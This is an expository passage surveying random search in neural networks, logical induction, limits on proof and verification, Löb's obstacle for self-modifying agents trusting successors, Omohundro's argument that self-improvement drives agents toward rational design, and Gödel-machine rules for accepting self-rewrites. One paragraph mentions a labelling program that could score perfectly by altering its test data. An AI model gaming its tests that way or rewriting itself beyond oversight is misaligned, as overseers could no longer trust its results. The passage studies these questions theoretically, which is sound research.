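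Vasylenko and Livnat write that the kind of learning in Valiant's model isn't obviously powerful enough to explain the evolution of life, and they object to his assumption that mutations are random. But Valiant's definition already lets the genome influence which mutations occur, by any rule that an efficient program could carry out. Parity functions are hard to evolve in the model because performance is an average, which doesn't show which responses were wrong. Storing past averages in the genome wouldn't solve this problem. The parity result is also weak evidence about real organisms, since they may never have needed a parity function.

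### Guessing the weights of a neural network

Neural networks are a large test case for random search. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights. Engineers normally set these by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Stochastic gradient descent does this using a small batch of examples at a time. "Guess and check" instead redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training examples. This is rejection sampling, with the distribution the weights are drawn from as the prior.

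Mingard and colleagues compared stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021). They trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points until each fitted the training data, and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test data came up. Their evidence suggested that stochastic gradient descent might be approximately sampling a Bayesian posterior. Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that do badly. They found that on very simple tasks, guess and check did about as well on new data as gradient descent.

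Later tests gave mixed results. Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that guess and check did worse, and traced the earlier result to the choice of starting weights and error measure. Its tests used at most 32 training examples. A completely random yes-or-no function would fit 32 examples about once in four billion tries. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky's *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proved that on a simplified problem, matrix factorization, guess and check gets worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper.

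Pakman and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains some of the disagreement. They used networks in which each weight was either +1 or -1, and estimated how many weight settings gave each level of accuracy. Guessing settings at random would have taken far too long, so they used random walks that avoided accuracy levels already visited often. The longest run took 645 hours. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical network that fitted them all recognized 28.5 per cent of new digits, compared with 58.7 per cent for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent. The gap usually narrowed with more data, though in one network it widened between 300 and 600 images.

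Even if random sampling would eventually produce networks as good as trained ones, it would take far too long. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random starting weights for Pythia 31M, a small language model, have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of producing a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one.

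This probability covers only networks that can be reached from the trained one in a straight line without the behaviour changing much along the way, not every equally good language model. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that this type of estimate is lower than the true volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that the basic method's estimate is very likely too low by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by measuring more often in directions where changing the weights has little effect, but they don't know how close the new estimate is to the true volume.

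The estimate also shows that guess and check can need far more guesses than examples. If we used it as the weight in the Occam bound, an error of 1 per cent would require about 83 billion examples. (This is only an illustration, since a language model never fits its data perfectly.) Collecting that much data is conceivable, but making 10^360,000,000 guesses is not. Gradient descent avoids the need for so many guesses because it uses each example to work out which way to change every weight in the network, while guess and check reveals only whether a network passed.

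Scherlis and Belrose think real training is unlikely to sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. They find more plausible the weaker claim that training lands in a region of good networks with probability roughly proportional to the region's volume. Consistent with this, an image classifier they deliberately trained to do badly on some held-out images occupied a smaller volume than a normally trained one.

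### Guessing near a trained network

Random guessing is much more effective when it starts from a trained network. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of a language model to produce up to 5,000 variants. They scored the variants on a small set of problems, kept the best 50 and had those vote on each new answer. On most tasks, this matched or beat standard methods of further training that used the same amount of computing. Among models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, random changes were more likely to improve the larger ones.

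They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts curves. Small random changes to the untrained network did almost nothing. After training on several kinds of curve, some random changes made the network better at continuing a particular straight line. After training only on straight lines, the network was already nearly perfect at this, so no change could help. The earlier training had in effect put knowledge into the generator, and the random search only had to choose among variations on that knowledge.

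Picking the variant with the best score out of many exaggerates how good that variant is. With 5,000 variants and 200 test problems, a variant's score can be as much as 17 percentage points above its true accuracy under the version of the Occam bound for imperfect hypotheses. Measuring the chosen variant's accuracy therefore requires separate test problems.

The improvements can be real without coming from better weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and gave each variant a fixed random preference for some words over others. With the same selection and voting, this raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while changing the weights raised it to 74.7 per cent. On an arithmetic game, ordinary random sampling from the unchanged model, followed by a vote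 without selection, raised accuracy from 66.6 to 92.1 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for changing the weights. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose bad variants would otherwise make the vote less accurate. These results don't rule out useful networks near the trained one, but they show that the improvements don't depend on finding them.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence that random changes to a model's weights find better networks when enough of them are nearby. It tested 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the 20 highest-scoring ones. In 12 of the models, some of these changes beat the original on separate school mathematics problems. Improvements were more common for behaviours that appeared across a wide region of weights around the original model. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, the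 search found no improvement in any model.

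## What an ideal Bayesian reasoner cannot prove or verify

The searches discussed so far are for hypotheses or programs that fit some data. People also search for proofs, sometimes for centuries, but the textbook Bayesian would never have a reason to do so.

### Certain of every theorem

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, as Savage's example of the bet on a digit of π showed. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace this assumption to two rules that follow from the laws of probability. Every logical truth has a probability of 1, and if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, however hard the entailment is to see.

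*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the second rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the claim as of "1 + 1 = 2".

A proof therefore teaches this Bayesian nothing. Let T be a theorem that someone has just proved, and H any hypothesis. P(T) and P(T | H) are both 1 already, so

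P(H | T) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

If an ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns a statement a probability below 1, the statement has no proof. The reasoner would have no reason to search for one, even to win a prize, because it is already certain which strings of symbols are valid proofs.

Real mathematicians change their minds when they see a proof. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but a textbook Bayesian could not treat Zhang's theorem as evidence for anything.

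### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. In later work he called a probability "dynamic" if thinking alone can change it. For example, a chess player's confidence in a move changes during analysis even though the position stays the same.

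In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is possible for a person unless they know it is false. Someone who hasn't worked out 17 × 23 can then give some probability to both 381 and 391, and drop 381 after multiplying.

Skipper and Bjerring point out that Hacking's rule doesn't require anyone to recognize any entailment, however trivial. A person can give 70 per cent to rain and 70 per cent to no rain without breaking it, as long as they haven't noticed the conflict. Hacking hoped that betting would impose some discipline, because a bookmaker who knew no more than the person might still win money from them. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that a bookmaker with the same blind spots would also miss the incoherence.

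Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal requires more of the reasoner. He treats "A entails B" as a simple statement that a person can be unsure of and then learn. This answers Glymour's puzzle about known facts. Suppose a scientist gives a theory a probability of 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the theory entails some known fact if the theory is true, and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. Working out that it does entail the fact raises the theory's probability to 0.1/0.18, or 56 per cent, without any new observation. But Garber still requires certainty about everything that follows from the way "and", "or" and "not" combine the simple statements, which Cherniak's calculation for 140 beliefs shows is far beyond anyone's ability.

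Skipper and Bjerring think that people fall short because reasoning takes effort, and that both proposals leave this out. They want the theory to describe what an agent can infer with the resources it has.

### No program is coherent about arithmetic

Unlimited time would not be enough to make a program logically omniscient. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute probabilities that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1. (Giving 1 to every axiom comes to the same thing, since each proof uses finitely many axioms.)

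Suppose that some program could compute such probabilities to any accuracy. We list all the sentences of arithmetic and go down the list, adding to a collection either each sentence or its negation. Let C be the statement that everything in the collection so far is true, and suppose that P(C) is positive. For the next sentence S,

P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S)

At least one of the two probabilities on the right must be positive, so if we calculate both to more and more decimal places, one will eventually be definitely above 0. We then add S or its negation accordingly. We have to work on both at once because no finite number of decimal places can show that a probability is exactly 0.

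The finished collection contains every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0 and the procedure never adds it. The collection is also consistent. Any contradiction would follow from finitely many members, so the probability that those members are all true would be 0, but the procedure kept this probability positive at every stage. We would therefore have a program that answers every yes-or-no question about arithmetic without contradicting the axioms or itself. Logicians call its answers a complete consistent extension of arithmetic.

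Results from the 1930s by Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser rule out such a program. One proof again uses the recursion theorem, to write a program R that checks whether the collection contains the sentence "R prints 1", then prints 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The axioms are strong enough to prove the result of any computation that finishes. So if R prints 0, "R doesn't print 1" is a theorem, and the collection contains both that sentence and its opposite. If R prints 1, "R prints 1" is a theorem, but the collection lacks it. Both cases are impossible. Putnam used the same trick against learning machines.

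A program can approximate Solomonoff's universal prior from below, but no program can do the same for the probabilities here. If one could, its rising estimates of P(S) and P(not S) would eventually add up to at least 0.99. Because the correct values sum to 1, each estimate would then be within 0.01 of its correct value. Running the program longer would give any accuracy we liked, which the proof has just ruled out.

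A program can produce estimates that converge to coherent probabilities. Mercier and colleagues build a collection of sentences by considering each sentence in turn and adding it unless the axioms and the earlier additions refute it. No program can always tell whether a refutation exists, but a program can assume there is none until it finds one, then correct the collection. The verdict on each sentence changes only finitely often, so every sentence ends up with a probability of 0 or 1. Mixing several such collections, each built on different assumptions about observable facts, gives intermediate probabilities that Bayes' rule can update.

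But the reasoner can never tell whether a verdict has settled or how far an estimate still has to move. Mercier and colleagues regard such a prior as useless to finite beings. They contrast it with statistical methods that work only for large samples, where theory at least shows how fast the error shrinks.

Their proof uses a modest idea of coherence. An older framework, by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, requires in effect that the probability that all numbers have some property be the limit of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the axioms prove each case separately, so the first n cases have probability 1 for every n, and the limit is 1. The reasoner would then be certain of the conjecture even if no proof exists. Mercier and colleagues extend this argument to show that such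 probabilities must be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of true arithmetic sentences, so even a program whose estimates settle only in the long run can't produce these probabilities.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

In 2012 Abram Demski proposed looking for programs that compute a sequence of probabilities for each sentence, converging to coherent probabilities. This requirement is weak because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, the sequence could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until the program proves it. Logical induction is the main attempt to require sensible probabilities before a theorem is proved.

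Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices. A trading strategy exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time exploits the market.

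Suppose each day brings a new program that prints a single digit, and the market prices "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the two can't both be true. The trader makes at least 20 cents a day without knowing what the programs print. A logical inductor must learn to price such pairs at no more than about $1 in total, even if running the programs would take centuries.

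Similar reasoning applies to the digits of π. If the market charges 20 cents for "the nth digit is a 7" and about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who keeps selling makes 10 cents a share on average. If no efficient method can predict the digits better than this frequency does, the price must approach 10 cents. Savage's gambler could use this price to bet on a digit too remote to compute.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets their criterion. It combines the efficient trading strategies, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. Every day the algorithm tries sets of prices until it finds one at which this trader can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

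Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) studied a simpler market that is exactly Bayesian. Each trader has its own probabilities and bets by a standard formula. Suppose two traders each hold half the money, and one gives an event a probability of 80 per cent while the other gives it 40 per cent. The price is then 60 cents, and if the event happens, their shares of the money become 2/3 and 1/3. Bayes' rule would give the same posteriors to two hypotheses that had equal priors and assigned the event those probabilities. The traders in a logical inductor are less like hypotheses because they need not assign a likelihood to anything. They may bet on only a few sentences, and their bets may depend on the current prices.

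The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because a program can compute each day's prices but not the limiting ones. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. One such sentence is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which, by another theorem of Gödel's, the axioms can't prove if it is true. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction with up to n symbols approaches 1 as n grows, and the same holds for proofs of up to 2^n symbols. But it never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length.

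The logical induction criterion describes improvement over the long run but guarantees nothing about any particular day, so an agent that has to act today has no assurance about how far it has improved. Someone could replace the prices on the first billion days with random numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only finite profits from a finite period of bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast their algorithm improves are poor and that it uses its resources inefficiently. The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about, so it leaves open Savage's question of when a calculation is worth doing.

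### Passing tests and being correct

Even if an agent only needs to know whether one particular program is correct, random tests can miss a mistake. Suppose a program should double any 64-bit number and gets exactly one input wrong. There are about 1.8 × 10^19 inputs, so a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding the mistake. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which limits a program's error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. If there are infinitely many inputs, no finite number of tests covers them all.

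Examining the code doesn't provide a general solution either. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To illustrate the proof, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program doubles every number. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then doubles its own input. This new program doubles every number if M halts, and never gives an answer if M runs forever. The checker's result would therefore show whether M halts, which no general method can do.

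Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, or of a limited run, such as whether the program prints a 1 within a thousand steps. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct. Programmers can write a program and its proof together, and avoid programs that they can't prove anything about.

### Knowing when to dismiss the teacher

A learner can have a correct program without being able to show that it is correct. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies a learner that asks a teacher questions and needs to know when it can safely stop. In the smallest example, the teacher's rule is the parity of a hidden subset of the last three binary digits of a whole number, so there are eight possible rules. Suppose the hidden subset is the last two digits, so the answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

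The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. The first two answers leave two rules, the correct one and a rule that depends only on the third digit from the end. The third question doesn't separate them, because adding the digits of 3 and 5, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, gives the digits of 6, so the answer for 6 had to be the sum of the other two answers.

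The learner may well be using the correct rule already, but the three answers can't prove either of the two remaining rules. A Bayesian who began with equal priors would give each a probability of one half. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, the answer would have left only one rule, and the learner could have dismissed the teacher knowing that this rule was right for every whole number.

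That certainty depends on knowing from the start that only the last three digits matter. Lu generalizes this kind of knowledge to any finite list of candidate programs that always answer yes or no. A separating specification is a finite set of inputs such that any two candidates that agree on all of them agree on every input. With such a set, a learner needs at most N - 1 questions to identify the behaviour of the right program among N candidates.

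Lu proves that no program can produce a separating specification for every such list, even when each list has only two candidates. Suppose the first candidate always answers 0, and the second, given input x, runs some program M for x steps and answers 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. Both candidates always answer. Now suppose a program supplied a separating specification whose largest input was 500. If M hadn't halted after 500 steps, the candidates would agree on every input in the specification, and therefore on every input, so M would never halt. We could then decide whether M halts by running it for 500 steps, and doing the same for every M would solve the halting problem.

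The difficulty comes from candidates that might be equivalent. If we know that every pair of candidates differs on some input, we can search for such an input, and each search will end.

Lu's simulations compare standards for dismissing the teacher, using rules with 8, 12 or 16 binary features. In one condition, 99 per cent of the inputs came from a restricted set and 1 per cent from the full range. One method dismissed the teacher when fresh test cases gave statistical grounds for believing the error rate was at most 2 per cent, which occurred in 90.67 per cent of 600 trials. A second method waited until the inputs that happened to arrive had determined the rule completely, which occurred in only 4.83 per cent of the trials.

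The statistical method met its own standard. After dismissal, the average error rate was 0.335 per cent, and none of the solvers exceeded 2 per cent. Some could still be wrong about rare inputs, and whether that is acceptable depends on which inputs they are, which can't be determined from the average error. A learner that could choose its questions from a suitable set supplied in advance identified the rule exactly in every trial, with 8, 12 or 16 questions. Knowing the structure of the problem thus made it possible to stop early and still be certain.

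Crude signs of success were less reliable. When a tenth of the inputs came from the full range, a learner that stopped once its predictions had settled had an error rate above 2 per cent in 193 of 600 trials.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An agent that rewrites itself has to judge a reasoner that may be better than it is. Suppose it acts only after proving the action safe, and wants to build a successor with the same policy. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that the agent can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The natural argument for that trust is that the successor will act only on proofs, and whatever it proves is true.

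Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks the last step. Suppose the agent and its successor both reason in an axiom system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic. If the system proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it also proves S. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then S".

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then S". The system can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove S.
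2. By assumption, the system proves that if S is provable, then S is true. Together with the first step, this gives a proof of "if L is provable, then S".
3. That sentence is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and S follows.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

The agent wants to trust the successor's proofs before it knows what they will be. But for any statement the agent can't prove, it also can't prove that a proof by the successor would imply that the statement is true. If it accepts only successors whose every action it has already proved safe, it has to do the successor's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The problem matters for designs such as the Gödel machine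 that accept a change only after a proof.

The agent can still trust a weaker system. Suppose we number a series of systems from 0, and each one extends the system below it with an axiom that everything the lower system proves is true. An agent that uses system 10 can prove that a successor using system 9 is trustworthy. That successor can approve one that uses system 8, and after ten rewrites there is no lower system left. Each successor can prove less than its predecessor, whereas a self-improving agent wants its successors to be more capable.

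In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues try to avoid the obstacle by replacing proof with probability. They show that a coherent assignment of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly. If its probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between a and b.

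The word "strictly" prevents a paradox. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when the reasoner assigns it a probability below one half. If that probability were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that it was below one half, and therefore that the sentence was true. If it were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that the sentence was false. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. The reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but never certain whether it is below one half.

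Christiano and colleagues prove that such an assignment exists but do not give a way to compute it, and the proof about Peano arithmetic shows that no program could compute it. Their result also covers only a reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities, and an agent needs more than that to approve a successor's actions.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors, which are computable, learn to trust their own future beliefs. Roughly, the probability a logical inductor gives a sentence, on the assumption that it will later give that sentence at least 80 per cent, approaches 80 per cent or more. Like the other guarantees for logical inductors, this one sets no limit on how long convergence takes. It also covers only later probabilities from the same algorithm, whereas a self-improving agent may want to switch to a different one.

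### Which reasoners the limits bind

Rice's theorem and the proof about arithmetic apply to every reasoner that a program could simulate, whether it relies on proofs, tests or market prices. No such reasoner can be perfectly coherent or judge every program correctly. Both results allow a tester that is sometimes wrong or that answers "don't know" about some programs.

A more powerful reasoner would face the same kind of limit on harder problems. Suppose it had an oracle, a hypothetical device that always reports correctly whether an ordinary program halts. Lu shows that it could produce a separating specification for any finite list of ordinary programs. It could also compute the long-run probabilities of Mercier and colleagues directly. But it still couldn't decide which programs halt when the programs themselves may consult the oracle, and it couldn't compute the probabilities that Gaifman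 and Snir require.

Löb's theorem limits only reasoners that require proof from fixed axioms, and unlimited time doesn't remove that limit. An agent that accepts strong evidence can adopt a successor without proving it trustworthy, much as most mathematicians rely on Peano arithmetic although it can't prove its own consistency. The agent has to accept some risk of error at every step. If each of 100 successive changes has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that all are harmless is about 37 per cent.

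## Which method theory recommends to a self-improving agent

An agent that accepts changes to itself without requiring proof has to decide how to weigh the evidence for them, and it can also change how it weighs evidence. According to one well-known argument, it would keep revising its reasoning until it was close to a Bayesian, whatever method it started with.

### Why self-improvement might lead to Bayesian reasoning

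In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) starts from what he calls vulnerabilities, which use up an agent's resources without benefiting it. His example is someone who drives in circles because they prefer San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. An agent's beliefs can also make it vulnerable. If its probabilities are incoherent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that together lose money whatever happens.

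Omohundro reworks a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. In his version, an agent with no vulnerabilities must have a utility function and a separate set of probabilities. The utility function scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility and revises its beliefs about the world after seeing what happens.

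Departing from Bayes' rule can also lead an agent to accept a losing combination of bets. Suppose an agent has the priors of the four-program example, and a ticket pays $1 if program B is running. The agent would give B a probability of 1/2 after "01", so before any digits appear it will agree to sell the ticket for 50 cents, with the sale cancelled unless the first two digits are "01". If seeing "01" then makes it certain of B, it will pay up to $1 to buy the ticket back. It can therefore lose 50 cents whenever "01" appears, and it gains nothing when other digits appear.

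Omohundro concludes that self-improvement pushes neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers alike towards the same rational design. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, claims only that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. (Yudkowsky's argument about Bayes-structure was about how minds reach true beliefs, whereas this one is about where self-modification leads.) The conclusion depends on four premises:

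1. The agent can inspect its own design and change it.
2. Departures from the ideal cost the agent something.
3. The agent can find those departures.
4. Repairing a departure costs less than living with it.

### Flaws that survive self-improvement

A vulnerability harms an agent only in situations that expose it. Omohundro describes a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. If such bumpers had been common while the species evolved, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. He infers that evolution removes irrationality only in situations that occur, whereas a self-improving system will consider all possibilities in advance.

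A bounded agent can't do that, because it doesn't have time even to check all its beliefs for consistency. It has to choose which flaws to look for, and it would do best to look for those most likely to harm it. It would leave many flaws in place for the same reason that evolution does.

The agent may be unable to find other flaws because it uses flawed reasoning to look for them. The online essay *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019) suggests that self-improvement may have limits it can't cross, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a whole number never gives infinity. An agent would be past such a limit only if it started there. The essay also argues that rationality is largely a design choice, since developers can build an agent that ignores the distant future or reasons from a false model of its environment.

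The essay's example is a program trained to label data. It could get a perfect score by changing the test data so that every item belonged to the same class, but in the essayist's experience such programs don't try this even when they have the chance. This is weak evidence against Omohundro, because his argument is about agents that choose their own design, and these programs don't.

One reader replied to the essay by imagining an agent whose design makes it certain that 51 is prime. The reader argued that the agent wouldn't build this certainty into a successor, because it would expect any competent reasoner to work it out on its own. The error would then disappear without the agent noticing.

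But this depends on how the agent checks its successors. If it tests them on arithmetic, it will reject any that correctly factor 51 as 3 × 17, because it gives that factorization a prior probability of zero, which no evidence could change.

The premise about the resources needed for repairs conflicts with another part of Omohundro's argument. He expects a self-improving system to divide its time and memory so that an extra unit of either would be equally useful wherever the system spent it. For example, it would compress or forget memories that weren't worth the space. By the same principle, the agent should stop calculating a posterior when further accuracy is worth less than the time it takes. Removing every departure from Bayes' rule would waste resources, so it would be a vulnerability in Omohundro's sense.

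### The best program for a given machine

Bounded optimality, the standard proposed by Russell and Subramanian, takes these costs into account from the start. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program l in environment E, including the effects of any delay. The bounded-optimal program is

the l with the highest V(l, M, E), among all the programs that M can run

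Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is always achievable, because its definition considers only programs that the machine can run. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. At least one of the programs that fit in that memory must have the best expected results under tournament conditions.

The definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify how the program works. Omohundro's ideal agent needs a utility function and a set of probabilities, but a bounded-optimal program may have neither. The designer uses the utility function to state the problem, and the program might do well by following a fixed table of responses.

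I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and computation that thinking takes. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as finding the best sequence of computations for each decision. Finding that sequence may take more computation than the decision itself. They avoid this problem by seeking the program that performs best over many decisions, which a designer can look for in advance.

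They also work out what is optimal in some simple cases. Suppose each unit of time costs c, and the machine has several procedures for making a decision. Procedure i takes time t_i and earns an expected reward of q_i. The best program then runs only the procedure with the highest value of

q_i - c × t_i

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters. In this version, which uses invented figures, the machine earns one point for each letter it sorts correctly. An exact update over all its hypotheses takes one second and gets 96 per cent of letters right. A search that tries a few hypotheses takes a fiftieth of a second and gets 90 per cent right.

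| Cost of one second | Points per letter, exact update | Points per letter, search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The search is better than the exact update whenever the penalty for each second used is more than about 0.06 points. If the machine has to deal with each letter within half a second, the search is better even without a penalty for time, because the exact update never finishes within that limit.

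Uncertainty about the deadline can also favour a less accurate method. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish before the deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. Running only the 7-second procedure scores 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21 on average, while running only the 5-second one scores 0.25. Running all three from fastest to slowest also scores 0.25.

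A search sometimes gives the same answer as the exact update with less work. For example, enumerating the programs in order of prior probability finds B, the most probable program given "01", after running only two of the four.

One can know the standard without knowing which program meets it. An eight-megabyte memory can hold about 10^20,200,000 different programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one for chess. A self-improving agent has to use its own computing resources to search for better programs, and it will see only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. In practice, it has to decide whether to accept the change it has just found.

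### How the Gödel machine accepts a change

The strictest acceptance rule requires a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the costs and rewards, the utility function, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The machine works as follows.

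1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the proof searcher tries out programs that write proofs, sharing time among them as in Levin's procedure.
2. Each of these programs may propose a rewrite of the machine's software. It can add a line to its proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observation of the machine's own state.
3. The machine checks whether the latest line has the form "switching to the rewrite at time t gives higher expected utility than not switching at time t".
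4. If so, and if time t hasn't passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every change the machine makes this way is "globally optimal", by which he means that making the change has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This holds because the machine goes on searching if it doesn't switch, so the value of not switching already includes any better rewrites it would find later.

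Suppose the present software would earn 100 points if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would earn 110. If the searcher would otherwise soon find a rewrite that earns 130, and adopting the first would prevent this, then waiting would earn more than 110. The required statement is then false, and the machine does not adopt the first rewrite. But if the searcher would find nothing else in the time available, the machine adopts the rewrite that earns 110, even if an undiscovered program would earn 1,000. That rewrite is the best choice given what the machine would otherwise do, but it may be far from the best possible program.

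The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. The machine gains in practice only if they are also true, because consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly.

Some useful proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that it's worthwhile without calculating the expected utility of either choice. Schmidhuber also imagines an environment that rewards pressing a lever, and a machine whose initial program starts with a long, unrewarded set-up phase. With axioms that describe the lever, a short proof shows that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing.

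Many improvements depend on facts that the axioms don't contain. For example, an image classifier might do better with a lower learning rate, which means smaller changes to its weights at each training step. Whether this helps depends on the images. Uncertainty about the images doesn't by itself rule out a proof, since the axioms could include a probability distribution over possible sets of images, and the machine could then try to prove that the change raises expected accuracy. But someone would have to supply a realistic distribution, and the proof would have to follow its consequences through millions of training steps. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) identifies obtaining the probability model and the proof as the practical difficulty.

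Limits on what can be proved are a further difficulty. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. Löb's theorem also prevents the machine from proving that everything a successor proves is true. Schmidhuber replies that undecidability results concern infinite sets of cases, whereas a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also writes that if a change has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This second argument is less convincing, because people regularly adopt changes that have been tested but not proved useful.

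### A total budget for mistakes

The Statistical Gödel Machine compares its current version with a proposed one on fresh data, and accepts the change only if the improvement would be very unlikely to appear by chance. Wu and colleagues first described the system in October 2025 and revised their account in 2026.

Repeated testing makes this harder than it sounds. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a useless change and the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 100 useless changes is

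1 - 0.95^100 = 0.994

If each of 100 independent tests has a 0.05 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 4.9 per cent. Even if the tests aren't independent, it can't exceed 5 per cent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

Dividing the budget equally requires knowing the number of tests in advance. Wu and colleagues also allow schedules that work for any number of tests. For a total of 5 per cent, test number k can have an error rate of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which gives 2.5 per cent for the first test, 0.83 per cent for the second and 0.045 per cent for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5 per cent, however many tests follow.

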